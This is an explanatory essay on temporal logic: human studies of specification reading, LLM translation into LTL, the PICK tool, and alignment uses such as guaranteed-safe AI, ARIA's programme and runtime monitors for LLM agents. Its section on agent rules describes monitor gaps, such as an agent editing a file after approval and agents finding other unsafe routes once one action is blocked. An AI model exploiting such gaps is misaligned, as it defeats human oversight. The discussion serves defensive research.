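Researchers often justify using temporal logic for robots by saying that people can interpret the formulas. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found that none of 25 papers making this claim had tested it on anyone but their own authors. It then reports a test with 62 adults, most of them volunteers from the general public and some from formal methods research groups.

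Each participant judged 30 cases, chosen at random from 60. A case showed the starting position of a game of capture the flag on a grid, together with a set of STL rules for the blue team's routes. Blue had to fetch the flag and bring it home while avoiding any red agents, which never moved. Participants chose one of three answers:

- valid, because every route that obeys the rules wins
- invalid, because no route can obey the rules
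- invalid, because some route obeys the rules and loses

The claim that every route obeying the rules wins is also vacuously true when no such route exists.

Participants averaged 13.6 correct answers out of 30 (45%), with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" could expect 50%.

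Participants tended to approve specifications. They were right more often than wrong about valid ones, but wrong more often than right about those that let blue lose, and both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped once they found one winning route, although they had to judge whether any route loses. The researchers found a similar bias when they reanalysed the trace questions from the LTL surveys by Greenman and colleagues. In a safety review, wrongly approving a specification is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because the reviewer misses cases in which the robot gets into trouble.

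Participants who were more familiar with formal methods scored slightly higher, with a rank correlation of 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match. The 13 participants in the "familiar" group were very confident, and equally so in their right and wrong answers. The others were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. A reviewer's confidence in a specification is therefore very weak evidence that it is right.

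The experiment also presented rules as raw formulas, as English with one condition per line, or as decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but their accuracy didn't differ significantly between the three formats, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. Longer and more deeply nested rules didn't lead to significantly more mistakes either, though all the rules were short compared with those used for real robots.

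### The second experiment: 65%

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, a NeurIPS paper with the same short title, tried to raise accuracy by making people work through examples. Each of the 55 participants judged ten cases as either valid or invalid. The cases came from a simpler game, in which the blue robot wins if it reaches its goal within 30 steps and never comes within one square of a red player.

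One group only had to answer. The other two had to draw three winning routes that obeyed the rules before answering "valid", or one losing route that obeyed them before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, a program immediately checked whether each route obeyed the rules. Members of that group could give up on a question after three failed attempts in a row, but the question then counted as wrong.

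| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Draw routes, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Draw routes, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65% ± 15%. Every group did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences between groups were not significant (p = 0.45). Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent and improved their accuracy little or not at all. But with about 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of ten points. The accuracy figures are probably slightly too high because they exclude eight people who had stopped trying.

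The second task offered two answers instead of three and used a different game, so the rise from 45% to 65% is not evidence of progress. Accuracy did not depend significantly on whether the specification was valid, so the bias towards approval did not show up clearly this time. Familiarity with formal methods made no significant difference either, but only seven participants rated theirs above 3 on a five-point scale.

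In the group without feedback, 34% of the routes people drew broke the rules, sometimes because of an off-by-one error with a time limit and sometimes because the participant had ignored part of the specification. But when the specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly had drawn more rule-abiding routes than people who answered correctly. This makes sense because three winning routes show only that blue can win, while a single losing route is enough to prove the specification invalid.

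One participant imagined a robot that was trying to get caught. After establishing that it couldn't be caught, the participant checked whether it could run out of time. This is a good habit for anyone reviewing a specification, because it makes them look for failures.

Experts can make mistakes with STL too. In the appendix of their preprint, Hurley and colleagues define "until" with its two operands swapped. The error didn't affect their experiment because it used only F and G.

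### How far the tasks resemble real validation

Like an engineer approving a specification, the participants had to consider everything a set of rules allows, instead of judging one trace at a time. But their task differed from the engineer's in most other ways. They knew exactly what winning meant, and anyone could have written it as a formula. A program could then have answered every question by searching for a route that obeys the rules and loses. In real projects, people have to judge specifications themselves because nobody has managed to write down the whole intention.

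Engineers also have simulators, colleagues, more than an hour to work, and some idea of how often specifications are wrong. Participants lost at most two dollars for a wrong answer, while engineers' mistakes can cost far more. Both experiments lasted a single session, so neither measured the effect of a term of practice.

The experiments measure one part of validation: whether people can see what a set of rules permits. Error rates in practice could be higher or lower. But people who can't see what the rules permit on a small grid with fixed opponents are unlikely to see it in a larger system without help.

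### What a learner can practise

Siu and colleagues suggest borrowing from the training of auditors and quality inspectors, who learn to look for cases that break rules. The exercises below do something similar. Nobody seems to have tested whether they make people better at judging specifications, but each can reveal errors that people may miss when reading a formula.

#### Separating traces

Suppose a learner wants to formalize the requirement that after an alarm the robot stands still until someone resets it. For each formula they try, they look for a trace that the formula wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects.

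| Attempt | Trace that reveals a problem |
|---|---|
| G(alarm → F stop) | accepted: the robot drives for an hour after the alarm, stops briefly and drives on |
| G(alarm → X stop) | accepted: the robot stands still for one step after the alarm, then drives on with no reset |
| G(alarm → X(stop U reset)) | rejected: the robot stands still forever because nobody comes to reset it |
| G(alarm → X(stop W reset)) | accepted: someone presses reset one step after the alarm, and the robot never stops |

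The last trace may be acceptable if a reset is supposed to cancel the alarm. The learner can't determine that by logic and has to ask whoever wrote the requirement.

#### Deliberate mutation

A user can break the model on purpose, for example by deleting the rule that makes the robot stop, and run the check again. If the formula still holds, the check wasn't testing that rule. The user can also change the formula to include mistakes people are known to make, as the LTL Tutor does. For example, dropping the G from G(alarm → F stop) leaves alarm → F stop. If both formulas give the same result on every test trace, the set of traces is too weak.

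#### Comparing formulas by machine

Two people can formalise the same sentence separately and enter both formulas in Spot's compare tab. If the formulas aren't equivalent, Spot returns a trace that satisfies only one of them, and the two people can ask the author of the requirement whether that trace should be allowed. If the formulas are equivalent, that is only modest evidence that they are right, because people tend to make the same mistakes.

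When part of the intention is easy to write down, a machine can check the specification against it. Given a specification φ and an intention ψ, it searches for a possible run that satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ. In the second STL experiment, this check would have found the losing routes that participants had to look for by hand. Hurley and colleagues also suggest having a program show reviewers the borderline cases, which in STL are the signals with the smallest margins.

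### Translating English into temporal logic by machine

Many people now ask a language model to write the formula. Comparing its answer character by character with a reference formula is too strict, since ¬F alarm and G ¬alarm mean the same thing. Most recent work on LTL therefore tests whether the two formulas are equivalent, often using Spot. This test is exact, but it assumes that the reference formula captures the only correct reading of the English and that both formulas use the same names for the basic facts.

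*Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) deals with logics for describing what groups of agents can bring about. A good translation into these logics may name the agents or facts differently from the reference, so a second language model judges any answer that doesn't match exactly. This model was chosen because its verdicts agreed best with people's, but it may make the same mistakes as the translator.

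In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models each translate 15 requirements from real specification documents five times, and marked the resulting 450 formulas by hand. They used their own translations only as guides, because a loosely worded requirement can have several correct formalisations. They conclude that current models are becoming viable assistants in a process that people still supervise.

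One of their measures, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If one of five attempts is correct, pass@1 is 0.2, pass@3 is 0.6 and pass@5 is 1. A pass@5 of 1 can therefore mean that four of the five formulas are wrong and somebody has to find the correct one.

#### Accuracy in 2026

Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test, in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*. They generated 897 different formulas at random, added rewritten versions of some, and turned them all into English by fixed rules. Three language models then paraphrased each sentence, for a total of 5,900 sentence-formula pairs. A translation counted as correct if it was equivalent to the original formula. They also ran the models on VLTL, a 2025 benchmark with only 42 distinct formulas. The table gives the results for prompts that included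 a few examples.

| Model | New benchmark | VLTL formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.0% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.4% | 73.8% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.5% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 46.7% | 69.1% |

Newer models will probably do better, but scores from different papers are hard to compare. Bayat and colleagues say that earlier work on VLTL reported scores of around 95% to 100% on a similar task.

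Accuracy fell as formulas became more complex. The best predictor of accuracy was the size of the smallest Büchi automaton the researchers' software found for the formula. The length of the English sentence mattered much less. Claude Opus 4.7 got only 48% right when the sentences were instructions to a robot moving between coloured regions, because it also had to work out which facts the words referred to.

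These figures probably understate how well models handle short, everyday requirements, because the random formulas include many that nobody would write, with up to nine nested temporal operators. But the English came from formulas, so every sentence had a definite meaning, which real requirements often lack. Even so, the researchers rewrote 29% of the paraphrases after reviewing those that no model had translated correctly. The rewriting raised the average score by 9 to 11 points.

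#### The errors that remain

Language models now rarely get the grammar of LTL wrong, at least with some help from software, but their formulas often don't mean what was intended. *LTLGuard* (2026), which combines small models with symbolic tools, raised Mistral-7B's share of grammatical formulas from 10% to 93%, but only about 40% had the right meaning. In the tests reported in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 93.7% of the formulas were grammatical, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the intended one.

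NeuroNL2LTL also checked its formulas for two obvious defects, being impossible to satisfy and being trivially true. About 86% of all its outputs passed every automatic check. Therefore, at least 58% of all outputs passed the checks but had the wrong meaning.

Wrong formulas typically look plausible. For "the red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first", the slides by Prasad and colleagues contrast the correct ¬r U (r ∧ X G ¬r) with the incorrect r ∧ F G ¬r. The incorrect formula requires the light to be on in the first state, which the sentence explicitly does not, and it lets the light come on again any finite number of times.

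Bayat and colleagues guard against such errors by translating the formula back into English and asking the user to confirm it. When the translation was right and their software supported the formula, the system found a suitable controller for 97% of requirements, and every controller it found met its formula. Whether a controller does what the user meant therefore depends on the user noticing a bad translation, and the researchers have not yet measured how often users do.

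The STL results are discouraging because translating formulas into English didn't make people better at judging them. The fixed translation rules also turn φ U ψ into "φ holds until ψ holds", which is as ambiguous as the sentence the user may have started with.

### Choosing by example with PICK

PICK, a tool from Brown University, asks users to accept or reject traces rather than approve a formula, and uses their answers to narrow down a list of candidate formulas. The candidates come from one or more language models or from deliberate mutation. PICK merges equivalent candidates and shows the traces in pairs.

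*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* gives the voting rules. If the user accepts a trace, the candidates that allow it get a vote in favour and the others get a vote against. If the user rejects a trace, the candidates that allow it get a vote against and the others get no vote. A candidate drops out after two votes against, and it needs at least one vote in favour to win.

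Suppose a user wants "when the alarm sounds, the robot stops" and means "then or at some later time". There are three candidates:

```
A   G(alarm → F stop)
B   alarm → F stop
C   G(alarm → X stop)
```

| Trace | User | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| alarm, nothing, stop, then nothing | accepts | A and B gain a vote, C has one against |
| nothing, alarm, then nothing | rejects | B has one against |
| alarm and stop together, then nothing | accepts | A and B gain a vote, C drops out |
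| nothing and alarm, alternating forever | rejects | B drops out |

Only A is left. The user has found the missing G in B without reading a formula.

The process can also end with no candidates left, which means the user misjudged a trace, none of the candidates was right, or the user's wishes are inconsistent. Each of these problems is worth finding before running a model checker.

#### How well it worked

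In the trial, 50 online participants new to LTL worked on three requirements about coloured lights, with candidate formulas taken from trained people's answers to the LTL surveys. PICK's users ended with the correct formula 56% of the time. The trained people had written a correct formula for the same requirements 43% of the time in one survey and 44% in the other. PICK had a significant advantage on only one individual requirement, "red is on in exactly one state".

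| Candidates for the requirement | Median traces judged, all users | Median traces judged, users who got the correct formula |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 10 | 16 |
| 9 | 13 | 14 |

The comparison with trained people favours PICK because the trained people had to write a formula from scratch, while PICK's users only had to eliminate wrong answers from a list that always included the right one. A fairer test would also have asked some participants to choose straight from the list. The researchers did this for regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. Judging examples clearly helped on two of the four problems, raising accuracy from 22% to 60–72% on one and from 26% to 66–70% on the other. Thirteen of the people who chose straight from the list used regular expressions regularly, and none of them solved both of those problems.

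PICK can only return a formula from its candidates. The learner in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* instead considers every LTLf formula up to a given size, as many as 5.1 million in the experiments. The user repeatedly judges a trace that satisfies one of the remaining formulas but not another. In one example, a user wants a delivery after every pickup, with no other pickup in between. The learner finds the formula after 16 traces with a plain-English hint from the user, and after 20 without one.

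So far, this method has been tested only with a simulated user who never makes a mistake. A single wrong verdict permanently removes the right formula. Someone who misjudges 3% of traces, as one of the better groups in the LTL surveys did, has a 39% chance of making at least one mistake in 16 traces. PICK had the same problem in early trials, when one vote against a candidate eliminated it and many people eliminated them all, so its developers raised the threshold to two votes.

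### From writing to judging

These tools could make it unnecessary to learn LTL. With PICK, users judge single traces, the easiest task in the LTL surveys, instead of writing formulas, the hardest. Language models will supply better candidate formulas every year. For a short requirement about two or three events, a careful user of such a tool may never need to read a formula.

PICK's developers argue that people will still have to judge whether the result matches what they meant, however good models become, partly because requests can be ambiguous. If someone asks for a pattern that matches the countries of North America, even a perfect model can't know whether to include the Caribbean. "Until" and "when the alarm sounds" are ambiguous in the same way.

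PICK also looks for traces on which the candidates disagree, so it may never expose a fault that they all share. In the alarm example, A would have won even if the user needed the robot to stop within two seconds, because no trace in that session had a long delay. The user has to think of the deadline unprompted, and also has to notice that *stop* should mean zero speed and not just a released accelerator, and that the alarm can never sound in the model.

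The evidence so far suggests that the skill is moving from writing specifications to judging them, rather than disappearing. PICK's users missed the right answer 44% of the time even though it was always on the list, and the STL experiments suggest that people find it hard to imagine everything a rule allows. Practice in writing formulas may still be the best way to learn what to look for, though this is a guess. Nobody seems to have compared trained and untrained people using PICK on the same requirements, which would show how much training still helps.

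## What alignment research needs from this material

Alignment researchers use temporal logic mainly to specify limits that they want to prove an AI system will stay within, and to check what a language-model agent does while it works. The proofs need more theory than most textbook readers learn, but a few well-chosen formulas can cover much of what is needed to check agents.

### Proofs about AI systems

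Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that testing alone can't give high confidence in a powerful AI system. They propose a mathematical guarantee built from three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

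Model checking verifies a specification against a world model on a small scale. The specification is a formula, and the world model is a transition system or Markov model. Dalrymple and colleagues name PCTL as one possible language for specifications. They use "safety" in a broad sense, so their safety specifications can include liveness requirements.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades world models from level 0 to 5, specifications from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10, according to how much safety each would provide. A careful, hand-written PRISM model of a small robot, with a formula for one hazard, would reach roughly level 3 on the first two scales. Its verifier level depends on the algorithm. Level 9 needs a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which ordinary value iteration doesn't provide.

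World models often have to include people, whose behaviour nobody can predict accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a person by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. In an MDP, the person's actions become choices without probabilities, so nobody has to guess how likely each action is. However, few useful guarantees can be proved if the set includes switching off every safeguard.

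### ARIA's programme in 2026

Dalrymple also launched Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme's web page lists a budget of £59 million. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents.

The plan has changed a lot since then. Nora Ammann, now the programme's director, explains why in *Safeguarded AI*, her programme thesis of May 2026. AI advanced faster than ARIA expected, so the agency cancelled the machine-learning part and moved £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. International agreement on a gatekeeper also became less likely. The programme ends in late 2027, and its applications now start with cybersecurity.

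The new plan still uses temporal logic. Ammann expects specifications to include "probabilistic temporal-logic claims" and limits on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. But she wants to model systems that mix software with physics and can have infinitely many states, so a tool that lists every state won't work. The evidence would often be a certificate, a mathematical object that may be hard to find but is much easier to check.

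The MDP with actions a and b has a simple certificate that assigns 0.4 to *start*, 0 to *goal* and 1 to *fail*. From *start*, the average next value is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 under action a and 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3 under action b, so neither action raises it above 0.4. Since the values are never negative and *fail* has the value 1, the probability of ever reaching *fail* is at most 0.4 under every policy.

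Mathematicians call such a function a supermartingale. The same argument works with infinitely many states, and a neural network can compute the function's values if a separate program checks that the condition holds in every state. Ammann lists a related function among the certificates that ARIA's tools should support.

ARIA's recruitment puts more weight on proof assistants than on model checkers. Its advert for a *Technical Specialist, AI / Computer Science*, which closed in May 2026, requires first-hand expertise in formal methods or programming-language theory, such as type theory, proof assistants or formal models of security. It lists category theory as desirable but mentions neither temporal logic nor model checking. This is only one post, but ARIA's funding follows the same pattern. *Safeguarded AI* (2026) offers £20 million for cybersecurity projects to produce software with machine-checked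 proofs of its key security properties. Because a specification may be incomplete, a separate team will try to break each system in every eight-week cycle.

### Rules for language-model agents

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies from the field. Thirteen relied on temporal logic, four on theorem proving and one on probabilistic models. These counts are rough. When the reviewers repeated their search four months later, they found only 13 of the 38 studies, plus ten older ones that looked eligible but that they had missed the first time.

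Many agent frameworks have hooks, which let outside code inspect each tool call before it runs. A monitor can use a hook to check the agent's trace against a formula. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) combines hooks with LTL in this way. The monitor needs no model of the agent, but it checks only the current run.

Suppose an agent must never run code before a person has approved it. One way to write this is

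```
G(run → O approve)
```

where O means "now or at some earlier moment". Past operators suit monitors because the verdict at each step depends only on what has already happened. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a tool called TemporalGuard that checks past-time formulas on conversations with a language model.

The formula has a serious gap, because one approval covers everything the agent runs afterwards. The trace approve, run, run satisfies it even if the second script is a different one. Metric first-order temporal logic can connect each approval to a script and add a time limit, here an hour in seconds:

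```
G ∀x (run(x) → O[0,3600] approve(x))
```

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, 2026) applies this logic offline to tool calls from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC. The formula above still fails if x is a file name, because the agent can edit the file after someone approves it, so x has to identify the file's contents, for example by a hash.

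Limits on rates also need arithmetic. *SoK* gives the example of a bound on false alarms over a rolling window. Past-time LTL can't express this directly, so the survey recommends a first-order logic with aggregation or a language for processing streams of numbers.

Rule writers also need to know which formulas a monitor can decide. On infinite traces, a monitor can never reach a verdict on G(asked → F answered), because a pending request might still be answered and a later one might never be. The rule needs a deadline, or the monitor has to treat the end of the task as the end of the trace, as in LTLf. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) cites papers on LTLf and on different ways of interpreting LTL in monitors.

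Blocking unsafe actions doesn't necessarily make a whole task safe. In one study that Dantas and colleagues describe, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is only one study, and the reviewers give seven of their nine main claims the lowest certainty rating. The problem is still plausible, since a rule that blocks one tool for exporting customer records leaves other ways to export them. A rule about the outcome covers more routes, but only if the labels can detect the outcome.

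Full model checking works best for agents that follow a fixed protocol. *TraceFix* (2026) uses TLA+ counterexamples to repair protocols for coordinating agents. For negotiating agents, *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) instead proposes checking individual messages at runtime, which is less complete but practical on a live system.

### A monitor built on a learned Markov chain

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, try to predict violations before they happen. Their household example is an agent that must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. The method has four steps:

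1. An expert chooses yes/no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state.
2. The researchers record 30 runs per task and count the moves between states.
3. They turn the counts into probabilities, after adding 1 to the count of every move the expert considers possible.
4. During a new run, the monitor looks up the probability of never reaching the unsafe state, which PRISM computes as `P=? [ G !unsafe ]`. If it is below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

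The added 1 has a large effect with so little data. If the agent left a state 30 times, had three possible moves and never made the unsafe one, the estimated probability of the unsafe move is still 1/33, or about 3%.

They tested household tasks with GPT-4o mini as the agent:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
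| Stop the agent below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the agent at a threshold of 0.9 did better on both measures than stopping it at 0.5. In separate tests on a driving system that doesn't use a language model, the monitor's false-alarm rate on safe runs was 0% at a threshold of 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7.

These results suggest that the monitor is useful, but they aren't a guarantee. Wang and colleagues calculate that estimating the probabilities to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, would take between 185 and 100,000 runs, depending on the domain and the kind of guarantee. They also assume that the next state depends only on the current one, but a language model's behaviour can depend on its whole conversation, a problem that more runs won't fix.

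Reading the paper is also good practice for assessing such claims. If every state in a finite chain can lead to the unsafe state, the probability of avoiding it forever is 0, however small the risk per step. So the query in step 4 is informative only if some safe state, such as a finished task, has no transitions to other states, or if the query has a time limit.

Their deadline monitor contains an off-by-one error. For G(p → F[0,K] q), it enters the state wait(K) when p occurs without q, then counts down by one each step. It reports a violation only if q is still missing one step after it enters wait(0). With K = 2, a trace with p at step 0 and q first at step 3 passes, although the deadline was step 2. Starting the countdown at K − 1 fixes this for any K above 0. The error does little harm in the driving tests, where a step lasts a tenth of a second. A reader can find it in minutes by tracing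 the formula by hand.

### Learning from a formula instead of a reward

Dalrymple and colleagues note that temporal logics can express requirements that reward functions typically can't. The usual way to train a reinforcement-learning agent on a temporal-logic objective is to build the product of the environment and an automaton for the formula, as a probabilistic model checker does, and reward the agent for visiting accepting states.

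A learner isn't given the transition probabilities that a model checker takes as input. Suppose an agent in a safe state has an unknown probability p of slipping out at each step. The probability that it stays safe forever (G safe) is 1 if p = 0, but 0 if p is one in a million. In the second case, 1,000 steps would show no slip about 99.9% of the time, so the learner could hardly tell the two cases apart. Any guarantee needs either a further assumption, such as knowledge of which moves are possible, or a formula with a time limit.

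The table compares what each kind of work needs. The last column is a judgement.

| Work | Logic | Model | Tools | Main skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed-safe AI | PCTL, among others | a model of the AI's surroundings | any verifier with a sound bound | reading formulas, building models, theory |
| ARIA's tooling | probabilistic temporal logic | mixed discrete and continuous systems | proof checkers, certificates | theory |
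| Monitors for agents | LTL, LTLf, past-time and first-order logics | none | hooks and monitors | writing formulas |
| Prediction from recorded runs | CTL, PCTL, some STL | learned Markov chain | PRISM | building models, running tools |
| Protocols between agents | TLA+ | the protocol | TLC | building models, running tools |
| Learning from formulas | LTL | MDP with unknown probabilities | automata libraries, learning code | theory |

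### The case against learning it

The strongest objection to formal guarantees for AI is that nobody has an accurate model of society or of a large neural network, so a proof that relies on a model of either may mean little. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to this objection.

They reply first that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is correct, but the bound falls quickly as n grows. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps it is only 37%, and someone still has to justify the value of ε.

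They also argue that accurate models must be possible, because an AI would need good predictions to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably. But the AI may be able to use a model that people can't read or a verifier can't search. A proof also has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs only one that works.

Finally, they point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that a proof is worth the effort. *SoK* calls verifying a whole pipeline that contains a language model impractical for now and treats runtime checks as a complement. Temporal logic therefore seems most useful today for monitors and for the ordinary software around a model.

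Someone who accepts all this might still do better learning a proof assistant such as Lean, which is closer to the work ARIA funds. Machines are also reducing the effort that proofs take. Proving the seL4 operating-system kernel correct took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. In a benchmark ARIA cites, language models produced verified programs from given specifications for 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

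As proofs become easier to produce, specifications matter more, because people still have to decide what to prove. Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Model checking is a good way to practise writing specifications, because a model checker finds a counterexample to a false claim about a small model in seconds, while a Lean user can spend hours trying to prove a false claim. Lean still looks like the better first choice for someone who wants to verify software or join a project like ARIA's.

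Machine-learning engineering is another strong candidate for a researcher's time. Much alignment research consists of experiments on neural networks and uses no temporal logic. People who can't yet train or evaluate a model will probably gain more from learning that first. Basic LTL is still worth learning for those who build agents, because many rules concern the order of events. No study seems to have compared these uses of time.

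### Three reading orders

The orders below follow from the skills each kind of work needs. Nobody seems to have tested them on learners.

#### Judging papers that claim guarantees

1. Read Merz's chapter for a short, free overview of the whole method.
2. Read Baier and Katoen's chapter 3, on safety and liveness, which explains what a finite test can and can't refute.
3. Use the LTL Tutor until the common mistakes are easy to spot, because a wrong formula can invalidate a correct proof.
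4. Read Parker's lectures 2 to 5, then sections 3 to 6 of the tutorial by Forejt and colleagues. They explain what "under every policy" means and why a stopping threshold is not an error bound.
5. Work through PRISM's robot example, where the best policy for a badly chosen formula goes through a hazard.
6. As a final exercise, take the ProbGuard paper and write down where the states, probabilities and formula come from, which algorithm produces the result, and what the guarantee assumes. Then find the deadline error without looking at the explanation above.

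Alignment researchers can skip the translation from LTL to automata, the methods for limiting state explosion, and TLA+. Mistakes in a paper are more likely to be in its model, formula or assumptions than in a well-tested model checker.

#### Writing rules for agents

1. Start with the LTL part of Huth and Ryan's chapter 3, which is short and includes practice with NuSMV.
2. Use the LTL Tutor, but also write formulas unaided, since that is where people make the most mistakes.
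3. Read the definition of LTLf by Greenman and colleagues, because agents' tasks end. Then read *Comparing LTL Semantics for Runtime Verification*, a journal article on what a monitor can conclude from an unfinished run.
4. Learn Spot's compare tab, which finds traces that separate two versions of a rule.
5. As an exercise, formalise the approval rule, write a small monitor for it, and run it on about twenty recorded agent traces. Include some deliberate violations, such as a script that changes after approval.
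6. Learn metric first-order temporal logic when the rules start to mention particular files, people or times. The paper by Kekatos and colleagues shows how to use it for agents.

Readers can leave CTL and Büchi automata for later, because a monitor checks one finite run at a time. They can also leave probability for later, unless they want to build something like ProbGuard. Lamport's video course is worth adding only if several agents follow a shared protocol, because they then have to check every possible order of messages.

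#### Developing the theory

1. Work through chapters 2 to 6 of Baier and Katoen, including the theoretical exercises. This is slow, but new results depend on these definitions and proof methods.
2. Do the exercises on infinite words in Esparza and Blondin, most of which have solutions.
3. Read Baier and Katoen's chapter 7, on abstraction. Dalrymple and colleagues reserve level 4 for world models that are provably sound abstractions of physical laws, and this chapter teaches the finite version of that idea.
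4. Read chapter 10 for the proofs about Markov chains and MDPs, then section 7 of the tutorial by Forejt and colleagues.
5. Write a small model checker for CTL, then one for reachability in MDPs, and compare their answers with those of NuSMV and Storm.
6. Find a certificate for PRISM's robot by hand, like the one above for a and b. Then read *Neural Model Checking*, a 2024 paper by Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues that Ammann recommends.
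7. Learn Lean by formalising a result already proved on paper, such as the split into safety and liveness. Add category theory for work on ARIA's foundations.

The chapter on partial-order reduction can wait, because the technique mainly speeds up tools that list states. The chapter on systems with clocks is optional, but it gently introduces models that mix discrete steps with continuous time. Theorists should also do some of the LTL Tutor's exercises, since the researchers in the LTL surveys made many of the same mistakes as the students.

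## How long it takes to become competent

No study seems to have measured how many hours beginners need before they can use temporal logic to a fixed standard. Surveys of formal-methods experts don't help much, because they cover where universities should teach the subject and why companies avoid it, not how long it takes to learn. Any estimate has to rest on indirect evidence: the workloads universities set for their courses, companies' accounts of how fast their engineers learned, and the mistakes people still make after some teaching.

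### University workloads

European universities measure courses in credits, each representing 25 to 30 hours of a student's time, including private study. Christel Baier, co-author of the 2008 textbook, runs the model-checking module at TU Dresden, which carries 12 credits and a stated workload of 360 hours. The University of Lübeck allots 180 hours to its course, with 60 in class, 100 for private study and exercises, and 20 for exam preparation. The workload of a course that the University of Marburg listed for 2020–21 falls between the two.

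Other universities list only the credits, including the University of Namur for its course and Konstanz for *Model Checking of Software and Systems*. TU Ilmenau's related course, *Verification*, has 34 hours on campus and 116 hours of self-study.

| Course | Credits | Arithmetic | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| TU Dresden | 12 | 12 × 30 | 360 |
| University of Konstanz | 10 | 10 × 25 to 10 × 30 | 250–300 |
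| University of Marburg | 9 | 90 + 180 | 270 |
| University of Lübeck | 6 | 60 + 100 + 20 | 180 |
| TU Ilmenau | 5 | 34 + 116 | 150 |
| University of Namur | 5 | 5 × 25 to 5 × 30 | 125–150 |

Some of the difference in credits comes from what the courses cover. Dresden includes ways of comparing and simplifying models, as well as probabilistic or real-time systems. Namur covers the first six chapters of Baier and Katoen and the chapter on systems with clocks, and a project counts for a third of the mark. But Konstanz and Lübeck both teach for four hours a week, and Konstanz gives four more credits. Credits probably depend on how a course fits into a degree as well as on how long students need.

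Katoen's current course at RWTH Aachen covers chapters 1 to 8 in two 90-minute lectures and one 90-minute exercise class a week. Students hand in a weekly exercise sheet in groups of three or four, and need half the points in online tests to sit the exam. The course page doesn't list credits, but Marburg had the same weekly teaching time, so 270 hours is a reasonable guess for the total workload. RWTH Aachen has announced the same format for the next edition.

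At Lübeck and Marburg, students are expected to work two hours outside class for every hour in it, and at Ilmenau more than three. These ratios can be used to roughly estimate the total workload of courses that list only their teaching time, such as those on probabilistic model checking.

| Course | Teaching | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Parker's Oxford course | 20 lectures, about 20 hours | 60–90 hours |
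| Bertinoro spring school, 2007 | 15 hours | 45–65 hours |
| ESSLLI summer school, 2010 | 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 hours | 20–35 hours |

The teaching times come from the University of Oxford's course listing and from Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2007) and Kwiatkowska and Parker (2010), both in *Lectures*. The Oxford figure assumes one-hour lectures. The totals for the two schools assume that people keep working after they go home, and many probably don't.

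The shortest course, at one of the two schools, covers more topics than the Oxford course. According to PRISM's *Lectures*, the courses at both schools add topics such as probabilistic systems with clocks, but go into slightly less depth. Even the Oxford course only aims to teach students to analyse "simple probabilistic systems" with PRISM.

Grabmayer's 2025–26 core course is faster still, with seven two-hour lectures scheduled within eleven days. Fourteen hours is enough to introduce most of the main ideas, but the schedule leaves little time to practise them between lectures.

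These figures are workloads that universities set before a course begins, and students who pass may have spent far more or far less time. The exam may not test all five skills either. Dresden's 30-minute oral exam, for example, can test whether a student understands a proof but hardly whether they can model an unfamiliar system.

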